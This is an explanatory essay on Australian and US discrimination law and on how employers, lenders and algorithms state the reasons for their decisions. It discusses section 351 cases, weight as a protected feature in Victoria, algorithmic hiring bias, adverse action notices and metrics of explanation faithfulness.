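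Greg Barclay worked at a public college in Victoria and was president of the union's branch there. In January 2010, as the college prepared for an accreditation audit, he emailed union members warning them not to help produce "false and fraudulent documents", which he said several members had witnessed. He had not told management, and he refused when his manager asked for names. The college's chief executive, Louise Harvey, suspended him on full pay and asked him to show why she should not discipline him.

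Barclay argued that he had written the email as a union officer, and that Harvey had therefore punished him for union activity. The trial judge believed Harvey's testimony that she had acted because he had spread serious allegations by email instead of reporting them, and that she would have treated someone outside the union the same way.

On appeal, two of three Federal Court judges sided with Barclay. They said a person's real reason for acting may be unconscious. Because everything Barclay had done was union business, they concluded that Harvey's reasons included his union role, whether or not she realised it.

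The High Court disagreed and upheld the trial judge's decision. Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan held that a court must simply decide why the employer acted, as a question of fact, on all the evidence. They found no basis in the Act for looking only at how the events would appear from outside. An employer will generally find it "extremely difficult" to rebut the presumption if the decision-maker doesn't testify. The decision-maker's testimony can be enough if the court finds it reliable, though other facts may show it to be wrong.

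A good argument for this approach is that if the link between Barclay's email and his union role had settled the matter, the college could hardly have disciplined him for anything he did as branch president. The weakness is that people don't always know their own motives. A manager who has absorbed a prejudice against older workers might sincerely swear that age played no part. That explanation would be honest but not faithful, because it would leave out something that influenced the decision.

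### "Due to your age mate"

Few employers write down a prohibited reason, but Terry Ingram did. This led to *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v CoreStaff WA Pty Ltd* (2020), a Federal Court case that has much in common with Dimitri's.

In October 2018 Ingram, a manager at the labour-hire company CoreStaff, was looking for someone to operate a grader, a machine that levels roads, for a client called Gumala Enterprises. The job was in the Pilbara, a very hot mining region of Western Australia. Peter Selsmark applied. Ingram thought his résumé looked acceptable and sent his details to Gumala. Its human resources adviser replied that Selsmark had all the right qualifications but that his age, 70, was a concern. Nineteen minutes later, Ingram wrote to Selsmark that there was "no joy with the role at Gumala due to your age mate".

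Ingram later told investigators that he had once been out of work for 12 or 18 months. Employers never got back to him, which hurt, so he had resolved to give applicants an answer. He said he had pictured a 70-year-old working 12-hour days in 45-degree heat and worried about Selsmark's health, but he insisted that this had "nothing to do with age".

The judge found Ingram an entirely credible witness, but CoreStaff still lost. According to Allens' *Labour hire company discriminates against worker because of age related assumptions* (2021), the court found that Ingram's assumptions about how someone of Selsmark's age would cope with the heat were the substantial and operative reason for the refusal. CoreStaff had to pay a $20,000 penalty. Gumala admitted encouraging the refusal, which is itself a breach under section 362, and had to pay $9,000.

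Ingram's concern for Selsmark was no defence, because he had judged Selsmark's fitness from his date of birth. But Ingram's honesty about the reason was useful to Selsmark, who had asked earlier whether his weight would be a problem. If Ingram had given no reason, Selsmark might well have blamed his weight.

A recruiter who reads about this case will probably conclude that giving no reasons is safer. That is unfortunate, because the decision was unlawful and the email only revealed it. Section 351 gives applicants a strong position in court, but it also gives employers a motive to keep them from learning they have a case.

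Employers can also write their reasons with a possible lawsuit in mind. In July 2022 Metro Trains Melbourne dismissed Penelope Totino, a senior manager who had made several complaints and a compensation claim. In the dismissal letter, the company said its only reasons were her medical incapacity and the need to fill her position, and denied that it was acting because she had exercised her workplace rights. The denial is much like a non-discrimination disclaimer, although her claim over the dismissal concerned workplace rights, not a protected attribute.

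The company won, and in September 2026 the Federal Court dismissed her appeal in *Totino v Metro Trains Melbourne Pty Ltd* (2026). The company had relied on both the letter and evidence from the two managers who made the decision, who explained their reasons.

### A mistaken belief about a disability

Employers can be wrong about the people they reject. Nicholas Shizas, a lawyer at the tax office, applied to join the Australian Federal Police in 2012. He had ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine and other joints. Medication controlled it well and he exercised most days. His specialist saw no restriction on his ability to do the work, and the doctor who examined him for the police passed him as fit.

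Patricia Batchelor, a medical adviser who had never examined Shizas, then wrote on his form that he did not meet the medical standards because of the disease. In March 2013 he received an email saying that he had "not met the medical clearance requirements", with no mention of his condition. He complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission, and the police reconsidered. In July 2014 Assistant Commissioner Shane Connelly refused him again, in a sympathetic letter that named the disease and explained that Connelly feared Shizas would be injured.

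In *Shizas v Commissioner of Police* (2017), the Federal Court held that the 2013 refusal was unlawful and the 2014 refusal lawful. Only the 2014 letter named the disability, but neither result depended on the letters' wording.

The police lost on the 2013 refusal because they could not prove who had made it. They said it was Batchelor, but she denied having the authority to refuse, and Connelly agreed. Nobody explained how her note became a refusal, so the presumption stood.

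Connelly made the 2014 decision, and he testified. Justice Katzmann found that Shizas's disability was a substantial reason for Connelly's decision, but that he had also acted because of the inherent requirements of the job. Recruits had to be capable of police work, and Connelly honestly believed that Shizas could not do it safely.

Connelly was probably mistaken in thinking that Shizas's condition could deteriorate suddenly during a fight. An occupational physician had told the police that the added risk of injury was impossible to quantify but "substantial". Her full report suggested that the risk would arise only if the disease got worse, which would take at least months. The court held that an honest mistake of this kind did not prevent the exception from applying, because section 351 depends on the employer's reasons. Shizas obtained a declaration that the 2013 refusal had been unlawful,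 but he did not get the job.

The result may have been different under the federal Disability Discrimination Act, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox points out in *When can discrimination be justified in a general protections claim?* (2017). The test under that Act is whether the person is actually unable to meet the requirements. A court must also consider whether the person could meet them with reasonable adjustments, which the Fair Work Act exception does not require, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers.

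Connelly's letter shows that a faithful explanation can still rest on a factual error, because it gave the belief that had actually persuaded him and that belief was wrong. The letter was far more useful to Shizas than the 2013 email, because it contained a claim about his risk of injury that he could dispute. But it did not mention that in January 2014 Batchelor had added a note to his form saying that Shizas currently met the medical standards. Connelly knew about the note, but Shizas learned of it only through the court case.

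The police also argued that Connelly had acted because of the risk of injury, not the disability. Justice Katzmann rejected this as "a distinction without a difference". She compared it to claiming to have turned down a paraplegic because he had no control over his legs.

Her reasoning would complicate Peter's example if he had made his mistakes at work because his disability left him in constant pain, though nothing suggests that they were related to his wheelchair. In an earlier case, *Victoria (Office of Public Prosecutions) v Grant* (2014), a public prosecutor's office had dismissed a solicitor with a mental illness for misconduct. The appeal judges found that the medical evidence did not link the illness to the misconduct, and accepted that the office had acted because of the misconduct alone. One of them thought an employer might succeed even where there was a link. Justice Katzmann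 did not have to decide that question, so an employer should not assume that the word "performance" in a letter will be enough when a disability has caused the poor performance.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The cases of Dimitri, Selsmark and Shizas concern direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of an attribute. Indirect discrimination happens when an employer applies the same requirement to everyone, but the requirement disadvantages people with a particular attribute and is not reasonable in the circumstances. For instance, a café that requires every barista to start at 5 a.m. will exclude many parents of small children. Whether the rule is lawful depends largely on how much the café needs it.

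Section 351 is much better suited to direct discrimination, because it depends on the employer's reasons, and a manager may introduce the 5 a.m. rule without giving parents a thought. It is less clear how far the section covers indirect discrimination. The federal and state anti-discrimination Acts deal with both, and they differ from section 351 in other ways too:

| | Section 351 | Federal anti-discrimination Acts |
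|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | Employment | Employment, education, housing, services and others |
| Who has to prove the reason | The employer has to disprove it | Usually the person complaining |
| Disability and job requirements | The employer must have acted because of the requirements | The person must actually be unable to meet them, even with reasonable adjustments |
| Where a case starts | For a dismissal, the Fair Work Commission, normally within 21 days | The Australian Human Rights Commission |

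Indirect discrimination is also much harder to recognise from an explanation. A manager may truthfully and fully explain a rejection by saying "We need someone who can start at 5 a.m.", without mentioning children or even knowing that the applicant has any. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare outcomes for parents with outcomes for everyone else, and even a detailed letter to one applicant cannot show that comparison.

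### Rules about words and questions

Australian law regulates some of what employers say and ask, but mostly through separate rules. One concerns sex-based harassment, which the Fair Work Ombudsman lists among the conduct that organisations have a positive duty to eliminate as far as possible. The Sex Discrimination Act defines this, broadly, as unwelcome and demeaning conduct towards someone because of their sex, when a reasonable person would have foreseen that it might offend, humiliate or intimidate them.

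A manager could therefore refuse a promotion for a lawful reason, such as poor sales, and still break the law by adding a demeaning remark about women. Unlike section 351, the test takes account of how words are likely to affect the listener. But condescending advice about a borrower's income would fall well outside its narrow scope.

Other rules restrict the questions employers may ask. Under the Sex Discrimination Act, for example, an employer choosing between applicants may not ask only the women whether they plan to have children. The question can be unlawful even if the employer hires the woman who answered it. Asking everyone about something the job requires is easier to justify. The police medical form that Shizas filled in had questions about 73 conditions or sets of symptoms, which is intrusive but understandable for a job that involves physically restraining people. It is less clear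 why the coffee shop needed to know Dimitri's age.

These restrictions keep information from people who might misuse it. But an employer that wants to check its hiring for age bias has to collect applicants' ages, preferably without showing them to whoever makes the hiring decision.

Section 345 of the Fair Work Act prohibits people from knowingly or recklessly misleading others about their workplace rights. If Sally's manager had told her that pregnant employees had no right to complain about training, knowing this was untrue, he could have breached that section as well as section 351.

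### When software ranks the applicants

All of the court cases so far depended on what a person was thinking. That test is harder to apply when software is involved. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), an interview study with recruiters, career consultants and AI experts and developers, cites an estimate that about 30% of Australian organisations use predictive AI in recruitment. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that researchers in the United States examined 4 million applications screened by one vendor's algorithms and found clear discrimination against Black and Asian applicants.

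Sheard identifies six ways in which employers risk discriminating with these systems. The training data may be biased, or the system may rely on proxies. The employer may set the system up badly, create new barriers for some applicants, fail to make reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities, or use the system to discriminate on purpose. Sheard prefers the term "algorithm-facilitated discrimination" to "algorithmic discrimination" because it keeps the responsibility with the person using the system. Sheard also warns that such discrimination is not always unlawful in Australia, because there may be gaps in the law.

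Deliberate discrimination is the easy case. If a manager sets the software to reject everyone over 55, the manager has chosen age as a reason, and the software carries out the instruction.

Suppose instead that a system has learned from a café chain's past hiring to give older applicants low scores. The manager sees a ranked list without ages and interviews the top ten, which excludes Dimitri, who is ranked fortieth. She can truthfully testify that she didn't know how old he was. Workplace Law raises a similar question about a chief executive who signs redundancy letters after reading a report from the company's personnel software. The question is whether the decision-maker was the executive or the software that selected the staff.

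Courts have dealt with the human version of this problem. If a manager rubber-stamps a colleague's decision, the colleague's improper purpose counts as the employer's. In *Totino*, the Federal Court explained that an employer's reasons may also include those of an adviser whose contribution was significant enough, even if the adviser had no power to decide. So if a prejudiced supervisor had put Dimitri fortieth, the café could be liable even if the manager knew nothing about the prejudice. The employer need not call everyone who took part in the process as a witness, but it must identify who made the decision.

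Software has no state of mind, and the Act's rule on a company's state of mind refers to its officers, employees and agents. A court might therefore accept the manager's testimony, as the trial judge accepted Harvey's, and conclude that nobody acted because of age.

Dimitri could also win, because the café has to prove that age was not a reason, and "I interviewed the top ten" does not explain why he was not among them. An opinion piece in Independent Australia argues that an employer may have to disprove a reason that it cannot see inside the model. The police were in a similar position over their 2013 refusal of Shizas, because they could not show how a note on a form had led to the decision.

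An employer that simply followed the ranking would probably be in a weak legal position, but this is a prediction. Australian courts had not yet given any guidance on hiring algorithms when *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm* (Sheard, 2022) examined who could be held liable.

Indirect discrimination law may suit such cases better, because it does not require intent. Dimitri could argue that the scoring system disadvantages older people and that the café has no good reason to use it. But he would need figures on how it scores applicants of different ages, which the café or its software supplier would have.

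An explanation could also give the manager's reason accurately without revealing anything about how the software ranked applicants. "You were not among our ten highest-ranked applicants" is the reason the manager did not call Dimitri, but it does not explain why he came fortieth. Nor will the general information about automated decisions that organisations must soon put in their privacy policies.

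A committee of the federal House of Representatives recommended banning the use of AI for final personnel decisions without human oversight, according to InDaily's *How to protect jobseekers from AI-enabled discrimination* (2025). Alysia Blackham, a specialist in workplace discrimination, found no requirement for such oversight in Australian law, as reported in the University of Melbourne's *Government must act to protect workers from AI risks, expert warns*.

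Oversight would help if the overseer could see what was going wrong. The manager in this example already makes the final decision, but she only looks at the ten applicants the software ranked highest. To notice that it was marking down older applicants, she would also have to look at those it ranked lower and know their ages.

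## Body weight: protected in Victoria, absent from the Fair Work Act

Peter Selsmark had asked whether his weight would be a problem before CoreStaff turned him down for being 70. If weight had been the reason, section 351 of the Fair Work Act would probably not have helped him, because it does not list weight. Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act does cover it. An employer who rejects applicants for their weight, and tells them so in the same words, can therefore break the law in Victoria but not in a state whose own law does not cover weight.

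### What Victoria protects

The Victorian Act prohibits discrimination because of "physical features" in employment, education, services and other areas of public life. The Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Physical features* lists height, weight, size, shape, facial features, hair and birthmarks among these features. Its examples of discrimination include a fast food company that hires only people of a certain height, weight and build, and a nightclub that turns someone away because of their weight. In 2020–21, 40.5% of the complaints the Commission received about physical features concerned work.

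The state's civil tribunal, VCAT, has ruled on what else counts as a physical feature, and the Victorian Equal Opportunity and Human Rights Commission's *Protected attributes* (2023) collects its decisions. Hair colour and styling count, but body odour and overeating do not. The Act might therefore not cover an employer who rejected someone for eating too much, though it would cover one who rejected the same person for being heavy.

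The Act also covers characteristics that people generally attribute to those with a protected attribute. The commission gives the example of an older New South Wales case, in which the Australian Jockey Club refused Gai Waterhouse a licence to train racehorses because her husband had been involved in betting fraud. The Court of Appeal held that this was marital status discrimination because the club had assumed that any wife was liable to be corrupted by her husband. By the same reasoning, a manager who thinks heavy people are lazy and rejects a heavy applicant for lacking energy could be discriminating because of weight, even if the rejection letter never mentions it.

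An employer may still discriminate where there is a real risk to health, safety or property, where a physical feature is a genuine requirement of the job (as in modelling), or where another law authorises it. VCAT found that Victoria Police had discriminated against officers by banning long hair and all facial hair except moustaches, but the ban was lawful because the state's police legislation authorised it.

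### One letter, two cities

Suppose a hotel chain rejects two qualified applicants for reception jobs, Marta in Melbourne and Sonia in Sydney. Both receive a letter with the sentence "We felt that someone of your weight would not suit our front desk."

Marta can complain to the Victorian commission or go directly to VCAT. None of the exceptions seems to fit a hotel receptionist. Because the Fair Work Act's presumption doesn't apply, she would have to prove that her weight was a reason for the refusal, but the letter makes this much easier.

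Sonia has no equivalent claim because the Anti-Discrimination Act in New South Wales does not cover physical features, though the charity End Weight Bias wants the state to change that. The sentence that would be Marta's best evidence is therefore of little legal use to Sonia. She might be able to argue sex discrimination if the hotel employs heavy men at the same desk.

The sentence would probably hurt one of them as much as the other. The legal difference would be the same if the chain had sent the letters to Albury and Wodonga, neighbouring cities on opposite banks of the Murray River. End Weight Bias' *Submission to the NSW Law Reform Commission* (2025) reports that the charity's members are regularly judged to be lazy or unintelligent because of their size. It also replaces the first "e" in "overweight" and "obese" with an asterisk, because the charity considers the terms harmful. Members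 of a campaigning group may be more sensitive to these words than other people, but replacing "your weight" with a medical term could well make the hotel's letter worse.

### When weight may count as a disability

Disability is a protected attribute throughout Australia, as Not-for-profit Law notes, so Sonia may have a claim if her weight is connected with a disability. A medical condition that causes weight gain may be a disability, and so may a loss of mobility that results from the weight, but being heavy is not obviously a disability in itself. The NSW Law Reform Commission's *Review of the Anti-Discrimination Act 1977 (NSW)* (2025), a consultation paper, says that protection for physical features might overlap with protection for disability but could also go further.

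The employer's beliefs matter too, because the New South Wales Act extends to disabilities that people are thought to have or may have in future. If the hotel had told Sonia it was worried about her heart, she could argue that it had rejected her for an imagined disability, even if she was healthy. The more considerate letter would therefore be riskier for the hotel, much as CoreStaff's concern about the heat did not protect it.

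The grounds for a complaint would vary with the hotel's reasons and with what it wrote:

| What the hotel writes | Marta, in Melbourne | Sonia, in Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone of your weight would not suit our front desk." | Physical features | Probably none |
| "At your weight, we worry that long shifts would be bad for your heart." | Physical features, perhaps also disability | Perhaps disability |
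| "We wanted someone with more energy." (The manager assumes that heavy people are lazy.) | Physical features, if she can prove the assumption | Probably none |
| "Your application was unsuccessful." (The reason was her weight.) | Physical features, but she may never find out | Probably none |

Protection can depend on the state or territory even for attributes on the federal list. Section 351 has an exception for action that is "not unlawful" under local law, so its protections for religion, political opinion and experience of domestic violence do not extend to New South Wales, according to the NSW Law Reform Commission. In the Fair Work Ombudsman's example, a real estate company rejected Isabella because of domestic violence. She would apparently have no claim under the section if she had applied in Sydney, but she would be in a better position in Canberra, where local law covers domestic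 violence. The Fair Work Act's separate section on dismissals has no such exception.

### Whether New South Wales will follow Victoria

In 1999, the New South Wales commission recommended against adding physical features to the Act because it thought the concept could not be expressed clearly. Its 2025 paper lists them again as an option and notes that both Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory cover them.

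One question in the paper is whether the law should protect features that people have chosen. Queensland's Human Rights Commission thought protection unnecessary for tattoos, certain hairstyles and cosmetic procedures. It reasoned that people with these features do not face broader structural disadvantage, unless the feature is related to another attribute such as race.

Weight is a difficult case for anyone who would protect only attributes people don't choose, because people disagree about how much control they have over it. End Weight Bias calls it a myth that people can control their size through diet and exercise. If protection is based on disadvantage, though, that dispute doesn't need to be settled. The charity cites research in which people judged obese candidates less suitable for employment, however physically demanding the job was.

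End Weight Bias suggests a definition that names size, shape, weight, height and visible physical features, and adds other aspects of appearance that no existing attribute covers. This partly answers the objection from 1999. A tribunal would still have to interpret the catch-all, but weight would clearly be included. The charity would allow narrow exceptions, for example where a pilot has to fit the seat.

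The review began in June 2023 and is not finished. The NSW Law Reform Commission received 215 submissions on its first paper and more than 2,500 responses to a survey. In July 2026 it published a second paper, *Review of the Anti-Discrimination Act 1977 (NSW)* (2026), on complaints and enforcement. In that paper the commission stressed that it had not yet formed a position or developed any recommendations. Submissions were due by 2 October 2026. The next step is a final report to the Attorney General, who must table it in Parliament. The government can then decide how to respond.

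In 2024, Queensland's Parliament voted to protect physical appearance, apart from chosen alterations, from 1 July 2025, but a new government postponed the change for further consultation. In Western Australia, a bill introduced in October 2026 would rewrite the state's equal opportunity law. *WA introduces Equal Opportunity Bill* (Raffaele, 2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in more than 40 years.

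### Weight at the doctor's and in a job letter

The setting can matter more to the reader than the state does. *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) remarks that suggesting a change in weight might be acceptable in medicine but could be disrespectful or offensive in a social setting. The paper gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a patient with sore knees has asked for advice about her body and Marta, who applied for a job, has not.

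Even in medicine, members of End Weight Bias report that doctors dismiss them or blame their size for unrelated conditions. The charity also cites research finding that people who have experienced weight stigma from health professionals often delay or avoid treatment. Some of its claims about weight and health go against standard medical advice, but it is still a problem if a tactless remark keeps a patient away, or if a patient never learns that her weight raised her risk of diabetes.

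The law also depends on the setting, though not always in the same way as people's feelings do. A Melbourne modelling agency may be able to lawfully refuse someone because of her weight, but she could be just as hurt as Marta.

### Different sentences for different features

Salimi and colleagues wanted to turn contrastive explanations into readable advice without suggesting anything impossible or offensive. The programs that generate these explanations often treat every feature as something the person can change. To see how people would phrase the advice, the researchers first asked 33 undergraduates to write guidance for rejected loan applicants. The students often gave only the target figure, and a few used more inventive verbs such as "negotiate".

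The researchers then sorted features into four categories, each with its own sentence template. The last column gives invented examples:

| Category | What it means | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable directly | The person can change the feature itself | "Reduce your loan amount from $13,500 to $12,000." |
| Mutable indirectly | The person can change it only by changing something else | "Take steps to increase your discretionary income from $400 to $600." |
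| Immutable, non-sensitive | The person cannot change it, but mentioning it raises no particular ethical concern | "Having a value of 10 years for credit history would provide a better chance of approval compared to a value of 4 years." |
| Immutable, sensitive | The person cannot change it, and mentioning it may raise ethical concerns, as with race | "Your race has contributed to your rejection." |

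In one classification of 131 features from six datasets on health, education and finance, only nine were directly mutable. Another 72 were indirectly mutable, 38 were immutable and non-sensitive, and 12 were immutable and sensitive. Most advice to "change this number" would therefore have left out a step or been impossible to follow.

The taxonomy's only sensitive category is for features that people cannot change, so weight, the paper's own example of a delicate topic, doesn't fit well anywhere. Weight changes through things like diet, exercise and medication, which would make it indirectly mutable. Marta's letter would then tell her to "take steps to reduce your weight from 110 kg to 90 kg". If a designer classified weight as immutable and sensitive instead, the letter would tell her that her weight had contributed to her rejection, which is less bossy but close to what the hotel originally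 wrote.

Salimi and colleagues filled in the taxonomy by hand for each dataset, so a designer can classify the same feature differently in different systems. They also recognised that the categories depend on the user and recommended adjusting them through a dialogue. But the templates do not address whether the decision-maker was allowed to use the feature. The researchers hoped that the sensitive category would help people who oversee a system to expose bias, but if nobody acts on that bias, an applicant only receives a calmly worded sentence saying that her race counted against her.

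### What the user test found

To test the templates, Salimi and colleagues recruited 60 people with relevant knowledge of health, education or finance, and excluded six who failed an attention check. Half of the participants had been assigned to the new explanations. The others saw a basic version that treated every feature as changeable, so a student could be told to change their parents' level of education to a bachelor's degree. Everyone rated the explanations in two scenarios for how well expressed, acceptable, feasible and sensitive they were.

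The templates received significantly higher ratings for feasibility in all three fields, and for acceptability in health and education. Their sensitivity ratings were also higher, but not significantly, although the abstract gives a more favourable impression. With about nine people per group in each field, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and they report using a test meant for paired ratings, even though the two groups were different people.

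The basic version was also a weak comparison. One participant who saw it called the suggestion that a patient reduce her age "essentially discriminatory", and another thought it highly unethical to suggest that someone change their sex. A participant who saw the new version found its statements factual and inoffensive, but added that other people could take them differently.

The test also did not compare settings. Explanations about health received the highest ratings overall, but they involved different features and participants from those about finance. To find out whether weight is easier to discuss in a clinic, researchers would have to show people the same sentence from a doctor and from an employer.

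The templates are best seen as an early attempt. Salimi and colleagues chose them partly because language models such as GPT-3 made mistakes with figures. Developers have since begun using newer models to write the explanations, as with the loan prompt that asks for "doable steps". Choudhury and colleagues worked on personalisation by learning which changes each borrower preferred. Even if a model had data showing that Marta would rather lose weight than retrain, it should not suggest weight loss when explaining a job refusal.

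### Could an employer use the strictest list everywhere?

A national company could avoid some of these problems by applying the strictest state's list of protected attributes to all its hiring. If the hotel chain stopped considering weight, Sonia would benefit and the chain would probably lose very little. Someone would still have to keep the list up to date and make exceptions for jobs in which a listed attribute matters.

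The same approach works badly for what the company writes. Suppose its software deleted every mention of weight from refusal letters. If a manager in Melbourne ignored the hiring rule, Marta would still lose the job, and her letter would leave out the sentence that could help her prove why. In a clinic, the same filter could remove the main reason for a patient's high risk score.

A fixed list of sensitive features has the same problem, because whether weight belongs on it depends on who is writing to whom, and why. The hotel chain has to check the law where each applicant would work and decide separately what to tell them.

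## Laws that require the reasons to be stated

The employers and lenders in the earlier cases could mostly decide how much to say, but lenders in the United States have less choice. If one of them had turned Evan down because of his income, he would have had a right to be told so.

### What a credit refusal has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age, or because someone's income comes from public assistance. A 1976 amendment also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B and in official comments on it. Lenders call the statement of reasons an adverse action notice, which is unrelated to the Australian term "adverse action".

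The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can give its reasons straight away or say that the applicant has the right to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

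A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. It can't just cite its "internal standards or policies" or a failing score, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. Nor can it just say that it consulted a credit report. If missed payments in the report led to the refusal, the lender has to say so in the notice.

For scoring systems, the comments add that no principal reason "may be excluded from disclosure", even if the applicant won't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan. The bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. There is no exception for reasons that are embarrassing or hurtful.

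The lender may choose its own wording for the refusal and need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A feature-based explanation therefore satisfies the rule, and Evan's lender could write "income" without giving the $42,000 threshold or any career advice.

The lender could also offer Evan a smaller loan. If he accepted, the lender might never have to discuss his income. If he declined, he would be entitled to be told why the lender refused the loan he had asked for.

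### Why tact is no ground for leaving out a reason

Adverse action notices have two purposes, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces to the history of the legislation. One is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. The other is to inform applicants, so that they can correct errors or improve their chances next time.

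An exception for tact would undermine both purposes. Lenders would decide which reasons were too awkward to mention, and could use the exception to hide unlawful ones. Applicants would also miss some of the reasons they most need to know. Someone whose file wrongly shows a bankruptcy might be upset to see it mentioned in a refusal, but otherwise they might never find the error.

A lender that discriminates on purpose can still put an innocent reason in the notice. Doing so also breaks the rule that requires it to state the real reasons, but the applicant can't easily tell. The rule therefore deters discrimination only if someone can compare the notices with the system that made the decisions.

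Telling applicants that they may ask for the reasons is a better way to accommodate people's feelings, because those who would rather not know don't have to ask. The drawback is that some people who need the reasons won't ask.

### A lawful refusal that has to mention age

Age is a protected attribute under the Act, but lenders may use it under the conditions in CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A loan officer who judges each case individually may not refuse someone for being 60, but may consider whether an applicant's income will last until the end of the loan, given how soon they will retire.

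A credit scoring system may use age directly if the system is based on data and statistically sound. The main limit is that applicants aged 62 or older must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. A younger applicant, such as a 24-year-old, can lose points for age.

Suppose that Nadia, who is 24, applies to a lender with a system of this kind. It gives 10 points for age to applicants under 30 and 40 points to everyone else, and the pass mark is 200. The figures are invented:

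| Factor | Nadia's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 34 | 31 |
| Income | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| Length of credit history | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Debts | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Time at current address | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Total | 178 | 202 | 181 |

Nadia falls 22 points short. If she were 30 and everything else were the same, she would have 208 points and get the loan. Her age therefore made the difference, and the lender was allowed to count it.

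The official comments describe two ways to pick the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Age comes first either way, by 24 points or by 21, so the notice has to name it. Even if the lender worried about how "age" would look, it could not cite only her credit history.

If the lender gives two reasons, the second is the length of Nadia's credit history if the lender compares her with people who just passed, or her time at her address if it compares her with everyone.

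A notice that reads "Principal reasons: age; length of credit history" could easily make Nadia suspect discrimination. The comments allow the lender to add that the Act permits age to be considered in certain credit scoring systems. Unlike with a non-discrimination disclaimer, the lender then acknowledges that age counted and explains that this was lawful. Nadia can't make herself older, but she can check that the lender has her correct date of birth, or try a lender that doesn't score age. She also learns that her debts were not the problem.

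The rule has a gap, though. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The bureau does not regard this as scoring age, as long as the second card covers a wide age range that includes older people. Nadia's age would determine which card the lender used, and so how much each part of her record counted, but the notice could probably leave her age out because it has to cover only the factors scored.

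A lender may automatically refuse a 17-year-old because minors can't be bound by the contract, but it has to give that reason. Lenders may also consider immigration status, such as whether an applicant is a permanent resident or a student on a temporary visa. Some applicants will find it painful to read that their status counted against them, but the lender must disclose it if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

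Lenders generally may not consider race, religion or sex, so a lender that named one of these as the reason in a notice would be admitting to illegal discrimination.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of its sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn, and the withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

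The CFPB explained the withdrawal in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) by saying that many of its documents had misread the law or burdened businesses, and that it was reducing enforcement. It made no specific objection to either circular.

Withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute, the regulation or the official comments. A lender that uses a neural network must still give accurate reasons, and cannot say instead that the algorithm is too complicated. The duty may be weaker in practice because the regulator is less interested in enforcing it.

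A rule published in April 2026 made a bigger change by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under this test, also known as disparate impact, lenders could be liable for indirect as well as direct discrimination. Lenders still may not treat people worse because of a protected attribute, or use a proxy in order to do so. The rule did not change the duty to send notices.

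The new rule makes some notices less useful for challenging a decision, even though they are just as accurate. Suppose a woman who has returned to work after raising children applies for a loan and receives a notice citing "length of employment". Under the effects test, she could have argued that this factor disadvantaged women and that the lender didn't need it. Under the new rule, she would have to show that the lender used it in order to disadvantage women.

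The rule may not last. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged it in federal court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit over the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### More than one set of principal reasons

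In Nadia's case, each factor had its own points, so the two official methods were easy to apply. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on another, so even a lender that wants to be accurate will find it harder to identify the principal reasons.

The faithfulness paper that traced the two purposes also examined criteria for judging whether an explanation matches what a model did. Two of them can be written as

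sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named features kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(the named features removed)

where s(x) is the model's score in favour of the refusal. By the first criterion, a good explanation names features that would support the refusal by themselves, so the difference should be small. By the second, it names features without which the case for refusal would collapse, so the difference should be large.

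The paper shows that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In an invented example, a model adds a total of 4 points towards refusal if an applicant has missed payments, been bankrupt, or both, and 1 point for many recent credit applications. An applicant with all three problems scores 5.

One explanation names only the missed payments. It does well on sufficiency, with a difference of 1, because the missed payments produce 4 of the 5 points by themselves. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because the bankruptcy still adds 4 points when the missed payments are removed. The other explanation names only the recent applications. It does worse on sufficiency, with a difference of 4, but better on comprehensiveness, with a score of 1. Which explanation is more faithful depends on the criterion, though both name something the model counted.

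The same difficulty affects a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. It compares a refused applicant with a reference profile that would have been approved, and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each factor. The factors with the largest averages, known as Shapley values, go into the notice.

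In the paper's example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. In half of the orders in which the factors can be added, the short history comes after high credit use and is assigned all 4 points. In the other half it comes first and is assigned none, so its average is 2. High credit use also averages 2, for the same reason.

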